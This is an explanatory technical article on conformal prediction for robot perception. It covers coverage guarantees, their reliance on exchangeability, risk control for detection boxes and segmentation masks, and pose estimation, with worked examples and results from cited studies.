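# Conformal prediction for robot perception and the loss of its guarantees under distribution shift

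## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and under what assumption?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error bounds on a model's predictions. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers, sized to contain the true one at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. It works with any model, however inaccurate, and the user need not know how the data are distributed. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it in the late 1990s. *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005), the first book on the subject, sets out the theory. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) is the current textbook treatment.

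Roboticists apply conformal prediction to perception networks, which find objects in camera images, label pixels, or estimate an object's position and orientation. The guarantee rests on the single assumption that the labelled examples used to set the size of the prediction set and the cases the robot later meets are exchangeable, which means roughly that their order carries no information. Fog, a new building, or the robot's own movement can break that assumption.

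### A confidence that nobody can vouch for

Suppose a delivery robot's detector draws a box around a pedestrian and gives it a confidence score of 0.8. If the detector is calibrated, about 80% of boxes with that score are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), which covers detectors used across different image domains, defines calibration this way and adds that it often breaks when the images change. The scores can then be too high or too low, and the error can differ by object class and size.

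Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime street scenes and ran them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Detection performance fell by as much as 62.90% at night. Confidence stayed closest to actual correctness in the YOLO family of detectors. So whether a confidence score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct depends on the network, and the robot can't tell from the score alone. A missed object has no score at all, and *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors give no explicit uncertainty for areas outside their bounding boxes.

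A conformal wrapper adds a margin to a detector's outputs without retraining the detector or correcting the 0.8. To set the margin, an engineer runs the frozen detector on labelled examples not used in training, records its error on each, and uses those errors to choose a margin for future outputs. If the detector is poor, the margin will be wide. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the framework as building on an existing predictor rather than solving the prediction problem from scratch.

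### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The original method retrains the model for every candidate answer, which is infeasible for a large network. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, which trains the model only once. It has four steps.

1. Train the model on one part of the data and freeze it. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number saying how far the model's output on input x is from the answer y. Larger is worse.
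2. Take n labelled examples that the model did not train on. These are the calibration set. Compute the score of each one against its true label.
3. Choose an error level α, the miss rate the user will allow. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. That score is the threshold q̂.
4. For a new input x, return every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂. This is the prediction set.

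Suppose a warehouse robot estimates its distance to the nearest pallet from a camera image. The score is the absolute error in metres. The engineer has 99 labelled images and sets α = 0.1, so k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the threshold is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.40 m, the robot reports every new distance as its estimate plus or minus 0.40 m. If there are no ties, nine of the 99 calibration errors are larger than 0.40 m.

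A fixed margin of 0.40 m is the same in a bright aisle and a dark one. If the score is instead the error divided by the model's own uncertainty estimate for that input, the margin widens as the estimated uncertainty grows, which gives an input-scaled set. For a classifier, a common score is the negative of the probability that the model gives to a label, and the prediction set then holds all labels above some probability. The coverage guarantee is the same for all of these scores, but the size and shape of the sets differ. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

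When the calibration set is so small that k is larger than n, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the method can only return every possible answer. This happens with fewer than 9 examples at α = 0.1, and with fewer than 999 at α = 0.001, which is closer to what one might want for a pedestrian.

### Why the truth lands in the set

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. The calibration scores are S₁, …, Sₙ, and Sₙ₊₁ is the score of the new example against its true label. We can't compute Sₙ₊₁ while the robot is running because the label is unknown, but the proof doesn't need its value. For simplicity, we assume that no two scores are equal.

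By definition, the prediction set contains the true value exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂, where q̂ is the k-th smallest calibration score.

That happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. If we insert the new score into the sorted list and it lands after the k-th place, the first k entries stay the same and don't include it. Otherwise, it takes one of the first k places.

Now comes the line that uses exchangeability, the only one that does: *because the n + 1 examples are exchangeable, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks.*

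The chance that the new score is among the k lowest is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up. In the pallet example, it is 90/100, or exactly 0.90. Without ties, the coverage (the share of cases in which the set contains the truth) exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), and ties can only increase the coverage.

The argument assumes nothing about the network, so the result holds however inaccurate the network is, and with 99 examples or 99,000. However, the score function has to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. If calibration images leak into training, the network will tend to do better on them than on new images, and the threshold will be too small. An exercise in the textbook describes a subtler version of this problem, in which an engineer has two trained models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set. The guarantee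 is then lost because the choice favours the calibration examples over the new one.

Coverage also doesn't guarantee that the prediction sets are useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a procedure that returns every possible answer with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise. It achieves exactly 90% coverage, even though it does not use the input. A robot's coverage figure is therefore hard to judge without knowing how large its prediction sets are.

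### One number, two statements

The 90% in the proof is marginal coverage, which is an average over both the new case and the calibration set. If a thousand engineers each collected their own 99 pallet images and tested the resulting threshold on one new image, about 900 of the tests would succeed. But a given robot has one calibration set and keeps the same threshold for months, so its owner wants to know how often that particular threshold will work.

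That second quantity is calibration-conditional coverage, and it varies from one calibration set to the next. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Replacing each score with the fraction of the population that scores no higher makes the scores uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold's coverage equals its replaced value, which is the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers and therefore has this Beta distribution.

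For n = 99 and α = 0.1, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. An engineer who calibrates with 99 images will usually get a true coverage between 0.84 and 0.95, but won't know the exact value. Coverage is below 0.90 in about 46% of cases and below 0.85 in about 6%, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem guarantees coverage only on average.

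One remedy is to use more data. The spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and at n = 1,000 the standard deviation is a little under 0.01. The other is to use a more cautious threshold. With the same 99 images, taking the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th cuts the chance that true coverage is below 0.90 from 46% to about 6%, but it also widens the margin on every image.

Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, calibrated on 200 images at coverage targets of 90% and 60%. They found that coverage was generally within five percentage points of the target for each of eight household objects. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since with 200 calibration images the standard deviation of coverage is about two points at the 90% target and three and a half at the 60% target. However, the 200 calibration images were also among the 1,214 test images,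 which made the test slightly easier than it should have been.

The Beta result requires independent draws, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Suppose someone randomly picks 99 images from a folder of 100 for calibration and tests on the remaining one. The 100 images are exchangeable, and marginal coverage is 90%. But fixing the 99 calibration images also fixes the test image, so coverage given the calibration set is either 1 or 0, depending on whether the prediction set contains the image's true label. Marginal coverage and coverage given the calibration set also both average over inputs, so neither gives the coverage for night scenes alone or for pedestrians alone.

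### What exchangeability means

A sequence of examples is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable examples need not be independent. The textbook gives an example with two variables that are each 0 or 1. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability 3/8 each, and the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have probability 1/8 each. Swapping the two variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. The variables are not independent, because seeing a 0 first raises the probability of a 1 next from 1/2 to 3/4. Drawing without replacement from a fixed pool, as researchers do when they split a dataset at random, is a common way to get examples that are exchangeable but not independent.

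Yang and Pavone give a good and a bad case for exchangeability in robot perception. The good case is their dataset, LineMOD Occlusion, which shows objects on a table. The people who collected it divided the hemisphere above the objects into equally spaced pieces and took at most one image from each. Yang and Pavone conclude that the images are independent and hence exchangeable. Views on a planned grid are perhaps not strictly independent, but the guarantee only needs exchangeability, which holds if the calibration views are chosen at random.

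The frames of a single video are not exchangeable. Frame 100 looks much more like frame 99 than frame 1, so shuffling the frames changes their joint distribution. Suppose the warehouse robot drives from a lit hall into a dim corridor and its distance errors grow along the way. If the first 99 frames are used for calibration and the 100th for testing, the test score will probably rank near the top, whereas the proof requires it to be equally likely to take any of the hundred ranks. Shuffling the frames before splitting them would restore the guarantee, but only for other frames of the same drive, not for tomorrow's drive.

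Weather has the same effect over longer periods. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, note that weather persists for minutes and may be rare in the calibration data, so an image taken in fog is not a random draw from the calibration pool. How much coverage is lost depends on how much the calibration and deployment distributions differ.

### From yes-or-no misses to average losses

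Basic conformal prediction counts a prediction set as either containing the truth or missing it, so a detector that finds eleven of the twelve objects in a street scene fails just like one that finds none. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to bound the average of a loss, such as the share of objects missed in an image.

The user needs a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it rises. For a detector, raising λ can mean lowering the confidence a box needs in order to be kept. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 (the general theorem allows any upper bound B), it must never rise as λ rises, and it must be at most α at the most cautious setting. Write R̂(λ) for the mean loss on the n calibration examples. The method picks the smallest λ for which

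n·R̂(λ)/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If the data are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next example is then at most α. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, the condition becomes (99·R̂ + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, so the mean calibration loss R̂ can be at most 9/99, or about 0.0909. This limit is about 0.0091 below α to allow for having only 99 calibration examples.

The term 1/(n + 1) is the new example's contribution to the mean loss if its loss is the worst possible. Suppose we knew all n + 1 losses and chose λ*, the smallest λ that keeps their mean at or below α. λ* can't be larger than the method's λ, which is calculated with the new example's loss set to its maximum. Because the loss must never increase as λ rises, the new example's loss at the method's λ is no larger than its loss at λ*. As before, exchangeability means the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ* equals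 their mean, which is at most α.

Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. In that case, 0.0909 is the fraction of calibration errors that lay above the pallet robot's threshold (9 of 99).

The bound is also fairly tight. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to a network that outlines polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1. The loss was the share of polyp pixels the network missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the average loss was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. When the task was identifying which of 80 object classes appear in a photograph, with 4,000 calibration images, the average was 0.0996 and the standard deviation 0.0052. Both experiments split one pool of images at random, so exchangeability held by design. The results are therefore no evidence that the bound holds for a robot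 that encounters images unlike those used for calibration.

A 10% bound on average loss is met whether a detector misses one object in ten in every image or misses everything in one image out of ten. The bound also applies only to the loss that the user specified. Taylor and colleagues used such a bound to calibrate the confidence threshold of a frozen detector separately for each weather and lighting condition, allowing an average of 20% of objects to be missed. False alarms ranged from 1.6 to 117 per image, because the bound did not limit them.

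Some losses do not fall steadily as the setting becomes more cautious. For example, as a predicted mask grows, its overlap with the true mask first improves and then worsens. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can fail almost completely for such losses, by constructing one whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever α the user chose. Replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee, but the results are useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead bounds how far the risk can exceed α in terms of the procedure's stability, meaning how much the risk changes when one example joins or leaves the calibration set. For a general bounded loss on a grid of settings, this bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n,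 provided that the draws are independent and the most cautious setting has zero loss.

*Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), is an older alternative to conformal risk control. For each candidate setting, it uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the expected loss exceeds α, and it keeps the settings for which it rejects that hypothesis. Unlike conformal risk control, it gives a bound that holds with a stated confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, and it does not require the loss to be monotone. However, the calibration examples must be independent draws from one distribution.

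## How is a guarantee put around detected boxes and segmentation masks?

The pallet robot predicted one distance per image, so each calibration image gave one error. An object detector instead returns a list. It proposes many boxes, each with four coordinates, a probability for every class and a confidence score. Non-maximum suppression removes near-duplicates, and a confidence threshold then removes most of the remaining boxes. The detector may return five boxes for a street scene with three pedestrians, and the output does not show which box belongs to which pedestrian.

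An engineer therefore has to pair boxes with labelled objects before measuring any error. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A matching algorithm picks the pairs with the best overall fit, and pairs below a minimum IoU are discarded. Each remaining pair has four errors, one per edge, and its predicted class may be wrong even if its edges are right. An unmatched object has no error to measure, so it drops out of the calibration set.

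The engineer also has to decide what counts as one case. If each object is a case, a crowded crossing counts more than an empty road, and several cases can come from the same photograph. Splitting the objects at random would put parts of one photograph on both sides of the split, making the test easier than a new photograph would be. Treating each whole image as a case avoids this problem, but a single loss has to cover every error in the image.

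### A margin for each edge

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, put margins around signals detected on French railway lines. They credit the basic method to de Grancey and colleagues (2022), who applied it to pedestrians. For each predicted box matched to a true object, the method measures how far the object extends beyond each edge of the box. The left edge's score, for example, is the predicted left coordinate minus the true one, which is positive if the box starts too far to the right. The scores for each edge give a threshold, and at run time the method moves that edge outwards by that amount.

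Suppose that we calibrate each edge at error level a. The box fails if at least one edge fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the four separate probabilities:

P(some edge fails) ≤ P(left fails) + P(top fails) + P(right fails) + P(bottom fails) ≤ 4a.

Setting a = α/4 keeps the error level for the whole box at or below α. This is the Bonferroni correction, which holds however the four errors depend on each other. With 99 matched boxes and α = 0.1, each edge gets an error level of 0.025, so k = ⌈100 × 0.975⌉ = 98 and the margin for each edge is the second-largest error in its list. At the same α, a finite margin requires at least 39 matched boxes, compared with 9 examples for a single number.

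The correction is more conservative when errors in the four edges tend to occur together. If the edges failed independently, the coverage in this example would be 0.975⁴ ≈ 0.904, barely above the guaranteed 0.90. If they always failed together, it would be 0.975. Real detectors lie somewhere in between, because an object half hidden behind a pole tends to have several wrong edges.

In the railway study, Andéol and colleagues compared the four separate margins with a single margin, which uses the largest of the four errors as the score and α itself as the error level. With the detector DiffusionDet and a 90% target, coverage was 96% with four margins and 92% with one. The sides of the boxes grew to 1.88 times their original length with four margins and 1.53 times with one. The drawback of a single margin is that when a detector errs mostly at the top, the box is still expanded by the same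 large amount on all four sides.

A margin in pixels is also the same size for near and distant objects. Ten pixels is a lot for a signal twelve pixels wide but almost nothing for one that fills half the image. The margin can instead be a fraction of the box's width and height. De Grancey and colleagues preferred pixels because a pedestrian close to the car has a large box, and a proportional margin around it would be too large to be useful.

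In vision-based aircraft landing, the detected box needs to contain the whole runway. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, studied a system that crops a camera image to the detected runway, finds the runway's corners in the crop and computes the aircraft's position from them. The position becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible. Their two detectors scored 97% and 98% on average precision, the standard detection score, which only requires the box to overlap the runway enough. When they also required the box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3% because nearly every box cut off part of it.

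Margins with the α/4 split raised the stricter score to between 53% and 57%. They added 7 to 12 pixels per side on average, and coverage was 73.9% to 77.1% against a target of 70%. The margins are small partly because the target is low, since α = 0.3 allows the crop to lose part of the runway in three images out of ten. The dataset also has only one labelled runway per image, so pairing boxes with objects is much easier than in a street scene.

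### When the class is uncertain

Calibrating a single set of margins on all objects pools trucks with bicycles, so coverage is guaranteed only on average across classes. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) calibrates the margins separately for each class, so that coverage holds within every class. At run time the class is also predicted, and a wrong class would select the wrong margins, so the method uses two steps to deal with this.

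1. For each class, take the calibration objects that truly belong to it and compute one minus the probability that the detector gave to that class. Set a threshold on this score at error level α_L. For a new object, keep every class whose score is at or below its own threshold.
2. For each edge, look up the calibrated margins of all classes in this set and use the widest.

Suppose the class set for an object is {bicycle, motorcycle}, and the left margin is 8 pixels for bicycles and 14 for motorcycles. The method uses 14, which is the right margin for a motorcycle but makes the box wider than necessary for a bicycle.

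With α_L = 0.01 for the class and α_B = 0.1 for the box, Timans and colleagues give a joint guarantee of 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891. This multiplication assumes that, within a class, success on the label and success on the box are independent. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, doubt that independence holds, because occlusion, distance and poor image quality make both tasks harder. They assume only that the two successes are not negatively correlated, which gives the same bound.

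The guarantee hardly needs either assumption. The method can fail only if the true class is missing from the set, which has a probability of at most 0.01, or if the true class's own margins are too small, which has a probability of at most 0.1. These add up to at most 0.11, so coverage is at least 0.89 however the two failures are related, and the disagreement amounts to about one case in a thousand.

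Timans and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and on the street scenes of Cityscapes and BDD100K. They reported results for six classes, such as person, car and truck. The calibrated class sets contained at most four labels on average, and both the labels and the boxes reached their targets on all three datasets. The only other approach that consistently met both targets took the widest margin among all classes, which produced very wide boxes. Using only the most probable class gave small boxes but missed the label target. The two-step boxes tended to cover more than 90%, probably because the widest-margin rule treats unlikely classes in the set the same as likely ones.

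They also tested uncalibrated intervals on COCO. When the interval for each coordinate came from the spread of predictions in an ensemble of five detectors, the intervals contained all four true coordinates in only 21% of cases. Intervals from Gaussian YOLO, a detector that predicts its own uncertainty, did so in 8%. Simple conformal intervals reached 88% to 89% against a target of 90%, with an average width ranging from 42 pixels for the best detector to 62 for the worst.

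### Fixed margins and input-scaled margins

Errors vary with an object's size as well as its class. On BDD100K, Timans and colleagues found that fixed margins were wide enough for small objects but covered clearly fewer than 90% of the large ones, even though average coverage was on target. Dividing each error by the spread of an ensemble's predictions made coverage more even across sizes but slightly widened the average interval. The guarantee holds per class, not per size, so this improvement is only an observation on that dataset.

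Running an ensemble on every camera frame takes a lot of computation. Ries and colleagues get the scale from a single detector, which they trained to output a variance with each coordinate. They compared fixed and input-scaled margins over 100 random splits of each dataset, using 80% of the predictions for calibration and 20% for testing. KITTI and BDD contain ordinary driving scenes, and CODA contains unusual ones. The IoU in the table compares the true box with the enlarged one.

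| Dataset | Coverage, fixed | Coverage, scaled | IoU, fixed | IoU, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.75 | 0.72 | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD | 0.74 | 0.72 | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 0.72 | 0.70 | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Ries and colleagues set α = 0.1 per coordinate, so the guaranteed coverage for the whole box is only 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60%. Actual coverage was 69% to 75% across all variants, including two in which they first corrected the predicted variances. Independent edge errors would have given 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%, which suggests that the errors tend to occur together. All variants satisfy the theorem, but 25% to 31% of boxes were not covered, rather than the 10% a reader might expect from α = 0.1.

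Scaling lowered coverage by two or three points but gave boxes that fit better. Even so, the IoU on BDD was only 46%, which means that an enlarged box containing the whole object has more than twice the object's area. A stricter target makes the boxes larger still. On KITTI, Ries and colleagues added a class set, following Timans and colleagues, and halved the error level to 0.05 per coordinate. With scaled margins, coverage rose from 0.76 to 0.88 and IoU fell from 77% to 70%. With fixed margins, coverage also reached 0.88, but IoU fell from 68% to 59%. On this dataset, the stricter target therefore increased scaling's IoU advantage from 9 to 11 points.

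Ries and colleagues present their CODA results, from a detector that was trained on BDD and had never seen CODA, as an example of what happens when exchangeability fails. However, if the 80/20 splits apply to CODA as they describe, the calibration predictions also came from CODA. The calibration and test data were then exchangeable, and the theorem doesn't require the training data to match them. The experiment therefore tests a shifted detector calibrated on data from the new setting, and coverage held as expected. It doesn't show what would happen if thresholds calibrated on BDD were applied to CODA. The shift did make the margins less useful, as they corrected a smaller share of badly placed boxes on CODA than on the other two datasets.

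### Objects that have no box

All the coverage figures so far are averages over objects that the detector found. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 pedestrians and the enlarged boxes contain 54 of those 60. Coverage is 90%, but 46 of the 100 pedestrians are not contained in a box of their own. Timans and colleagues state this limit. Raising the confidence threshold can make the results look better, because it removes hard objects from the calibration set, which shrinks the margins.

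In the railway study, YOLOv5m had the lowest average precision (0.23) of three detectors that had no extra training on railway images, but it needed the smallest margins. Andéol and colleagues explain that it returned few boxes and placed them well.

They then treated each image as a single case and applied conformal risk control. The loss was the share of signals in the image that the enlarged boxes did not fully cover, so missed signals now counted. For YOLOv5m and a second detector, DETR, no margin could bring the average loss down to 10%, because in too many images the detectors returned no box to enlarge. After extra training on railway images, YOLOv5m could meet the target, but only with boxes about 13 times as wide and tall, compared with 1.3 times in the earlier test that counted only matched boxes. DiffusionDet, which had the best average precision, needed a factor of about 3.

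The true miss rate could be higher than these results suggest. To build the dataset, Andéol and colleagues ran a detector with a low confidence threshold over 41 videos, kept the frames where it detected something, and labelled all visible signals in those frames by hand. A signal the detector missed could enter the dataset only if the detector picked up something else in the same frame, so such signals are probably rarer in the dataset than on the track.

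A poor detector can meet a bound on the average miss rate if most images contain nothing to miss. Andéol and colleagues set the loss to zero for images without any signal. If the same rule is used for pedestrians and only one frame in twenty contains a pedestrian, a detector that never finds one has an average loss of 0.05 and meets a 10% target. An engineer who wants to bound missed pedestrians should therefore calibrate and report on frames that contain at least one.

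### Setting the confidence threshold first

The railway study fixed the confidence threshold at 0.3. A lower threshold would have brought back some of the missing boxes, so it makes sense to calibrate the threshold too. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the threshold first, then the box margin and the class sets.

The first step uses a loss that compares the number of kept boxes with the number of true objects. In the milder version, an image with ten objects and eight kept boxes has a loss of 0.2. This loss ignores where the boxes are, so it would still be 0.2 if none of the eight boxes were near an object. The second step accounts for location by matching every true object to the nearest kept box, with no minimum overlap. Its loss is the share of objects not fully covered by their matched boxes after those boxes are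 enlarged. An object that the detector missed therefore still counts, and covering it may require enlarging a nearby object's box.

The order of the steps creates a statistical problem. The margin depends on which boxes pass the threshold, and the threshold depends on the calibration images but not on the new image. The n + 1 images no longer have equal roles, as the proof of conformal risk control requires. If we knew the losses on the new image, we could choose a threshold from all n + 1 images, and the symmetry would return. We can't compute that ideal threshold, but we can find a limit on each side of it:

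- A cautious threshold comes from assuming the largest possible loss on the new image. It keeps at least as many boxes as the ideal one.
- An optimistic threshold comes from assuming zero loss on the new image. It keeps at most as many boxes as the ideal one.

The method calibrates the margin and the class sets with the optimistic threshold, which keeps fewer boxes and so requires a larger margin. On new images it uses the cautious threshold, which keeps more boxes. Both choices are conservative, and the expected location and class losses stay within their targets. The argument assumes that additional boxes never increase the loss. This can fail when the matching rule reassigns an object to an added box that covers it less well. Andéol and colleagues then apply the usual correction for non-monotone losses.

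The test used COCO's 5,000 validation images, half for calibration and half for testing. The error levels were 0.02 for the number of boxes and 0.05 each for location and class, or 0.1 for location and class together. With DETR, the joint loss was between 0.083 and 0.100, so the bound held. The validation images may have influenced the choice of the detectors' settings, which the paper acknowledges could break the assumptions.

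The output sizes are less encouraging. The matching rule that gave DETR its smallest boxes, only 1.06 times their original side length, left 44 of COCO's 80 classes in the average set. The rule that gave the smallest class sets, with 1.04 labels on average, made the boxes 15 times as long on each side. A compromise between the two rules made the sides 1.4 times as long and left about 9 classes in the average set. The small boxes also depended on a mild loss that counts the uncovered share of each object's area. When the loss counted every object that was not entirely inside its box, the best result was boxes 1.58 times their original side length.

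The method does not limit false alarms. DETR kept 19 or 26 boxes per image, depending on the loss used in the first step, while COCO images contain about seven labelled objects on average. Most of the boxes therefore match no labelled object, and a robot that braked for every box would make little progress. The thresholds that Taylor and colleagues calibrated for fog and night don't limit false alarms either.

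The repair for non-monotone losses, which replaces each setting's loss with the largest loss over all more cautious settings, doesn't help here. Almost every box is a false alarm at the most cautious setting, so every other setting is assigned the same high loss. Andéol and colleagues mention a medical study that instead used *Learn then Test* to bound missed objects and false alarms at the same time. But if the detector can't separate objects from background well enough, no setting will pass the test.

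### Masks: counting the missed pixels

A segmentation network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a class such as "pedestrian", and the predicted mask usually contains all pixels above 0.5. The most direct use of conformal prediction would enlarge the mask so that it contains every pedestrian pixel in 90% of images. A single missed pixel would then make the image a failure, so the threshold would have to drop to the level of the least likely pedestrian pixel. A Bonferroni correction over pixels would require too much data. A 720 by 1,280 image has 921,600 pixels, and an error level of 0.1/921,600 per pixel would need more than nine million calibration images.

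Angelopoulos and colleagues instead control the average share of missed object pixels, as in the polyp experiment. Their mask contains all pixels with a probability of at least 1 − λ. Raising λ lowers this threshold, so the mask can only grow and the share of missed pixels can only fall, as conformal risk control requires.

In a small example, 10 of the 25 pixels in a patch show a pedestrian. The network gives these ten pixels the probabilities 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.15. Eight of the 15 background pixels have probabilities of 0.60, 0.45, 0.35, 0.32, 0.25, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.12, and the rest are below 0.1. We choose a threshold using 19 other labelled images and α = 0.1, so conformal risk control requires (sum of the 19 losses + 1)/20 ≤ 0.1.

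| Pixel threshold | Sum of the 19 calibration losses | (Sum + 1)/20 | Pedestrian pixels kept in the new patch | Background pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.170 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 15 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.095 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 15 |

The highest threshold in the table that passes is 0.3. At that threshold, the mask for the new patch misses one of the ten pedestrian pixels and wrongly includes four background pixels. Including the last pedestrian pixel would require lowering the threshold to 0.15, which would also let in seven background pixels. As with boxes, the guarantee does not limit false alarms. The same procedure works on an occupancy map, in which a navigating robot marks the cells of space that contain something.

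The share of missed pixels also depends heavily on large objects. If a pedestrian close to the camera covers 3,000 pixels and a distant one covers 30, missing the distant one entirely means missing about 1% of the pedestrian pixels, which is well within a 10% target.

Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026), in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, measured a similar effect on medical images. They left the predicted mask unchanged and marked pixels likely to be wrong, so that a reviewer could check them. The loss was the share of wrong pixels left unmarked. With one threshold for the whole image, the average loss met its target, but 31.8% of the errors away from the predicted outline were unmarked in photographs of skin lesions, and 36.4% in breast ultrasound images. Most errors lie in a thin band along the outline, so covering that band was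 enough to meet the target.

Separate thresholds for the band and for the rest of the image reduced these figures to 19.3% and 20.9%, but increased the marked area by 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points. Errors in a street scene may follow the same pattern, with many harmless ones along the edges of cars and a few serious ones where the network missed a whole object. For a robot, it therefore seems wise to calibrate separately for small or distant objects, if there are enough labelled examples.

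Lowering the threshold may not recover every missed object. Paul and colleagues cite a study of tumours in PET/CT scans in which a single threshold could guarantee a bound on the share of tumour volume missed, but not on the number of tumours missed completely. The network had assigned almost no probability to some tumours, so no useful threshold could recover them. A similar problem arises when a detector returns no box for an image.

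Mossina and colleagues produce masks in which a pixel can have several labels, so an ambiguous strip could be labelled "road or pavement". Brunekreef and colleagues calibrate scores for individual pixels but pool them across images and image regions, which helps when there are few labelled images.

### Updating a driving segmenter for rain and night

In driving, risk control on masks can also be used to decide whether a car should accept a new version of its segmentation network. Extra training on rain and night scenes may make the network worse at ordinary daytime ones. *RALC* (Yin, 2026) keeps both versions and chooses, for each pixel, whether to use the new version's label. The loss is the number of additional mislabeled pixels in an ordinary daytime image, or zero if the number falls. The limit on the average loss is about 9,694 pixels, roughly 1% of an image.

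The main obstacle is the worst-case term for the new image, since an update could in principle introduce errors in all 921,600 pixels. With ten calibration images, this term alone would add 921,600/11, or about 83,800 pixels, to the estimated loss, so no change would ever fit the budget. But each changed label can add at most one error. Yin therefore replaces the worst case with the number of labels the method proposes to change in that image, which the car can count without knowing the correct labels. With ten calibration images, the method can change at most 11 × 9,694 pixels in an image, or about 12% of it. It starts with the largest set of changes and shrinks it until the estimated loss fits the budget.

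Yin tested this on one image from each of 1,000 BDD100K videos, which avoids similar neighbouring frames. For SegFormer-B2, one of the segmenters, the average IoU over classes in rain, snow, fog and darkness was 32.6% with the old version and 41.4% with the new one. With ten calibration images, accepting or rejecting the update for each whole image gave 33.8%, and choosing pixel by pixel gave 37.0%. With 250 calibration images, both rules accepted the update in full.

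The new version had been within the budget all along, with about 3,100 additional errors per normal image. The pixel-by-pixel rule therefore lost 4.4 points only because ten images were too few to show this. The guarantee also applies only to dry daytime scenes like those in the calibration set. Yin measured an improvement in rain and at night, where the update is supposed to help, but has no bound on the errors there.

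## How is a guarantee put around an estimated pose?

A robot arm reaching for a mug needs the mug's pose, which describes where the mug is in three dimensions and which way its handle points. The pose consists of three translations (sideways, vertical and depth) and three rotations (roll, pitch and yaw), all relative to the camera. A box or mask in the image doesn't provide this information.

The simplest approach is to calibrate an interval for each of the six numbers, as with the four edges of a box. Stutts and colleagues (2023) did this for a robot that tracks its own movement by camera. But angles cause two problems that box edges don't. Headings of 179° and −179° are only 2° apart, although subtracting one from the other gives 358°. And when an object points almost straight up, roll and yaw turn it about nearly the same axis, so very different pairs of angles can describe nearly the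 same orientation.

The six errors also depend on each other. A small error in rotation can partly cancel an error in position, so the object's outline still fits the image. Six separate intervals don't capture this dependence, so they include many combinations of position and rotation that don't fit the image.

### From heatmaps to circles

Yang and Pavone calibrate errors in the image, where the unit is the pixel, and then use geometry to work out which poses are possible. Their method needs a 3D model of the object with about ten marked keypoints, such as the tip of a toy duck's beak. For each keypoint, a network produces a heatmap, which gives every pixel a probability of being the keypoint's location. The most probable pixel is qₖ and its probability, the peak confidence, is pₖ. If the true location is yₖ, the nonconformity score of the image is

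s = maxₖ pₖ‖yₖ − qₖ‖.

The score is the largest keypoint error after each error is multiplied by the confidence pₖ of its peak, so it is highest when a peak has high confidence but is far from the true keypoint. Split conformal prediction turns the calibration scores into a threshold q̂. A new image's score is at most q̂ exactly when every true keypoint lies within q̂/pₖ pixels of its peak, so the prediction set is a circle of that radius around each peak. With a threshold of 8 pixels, the radius is 10 pixels at a confidence of 0.8 and 80 pixels at a confidence of 0.1.

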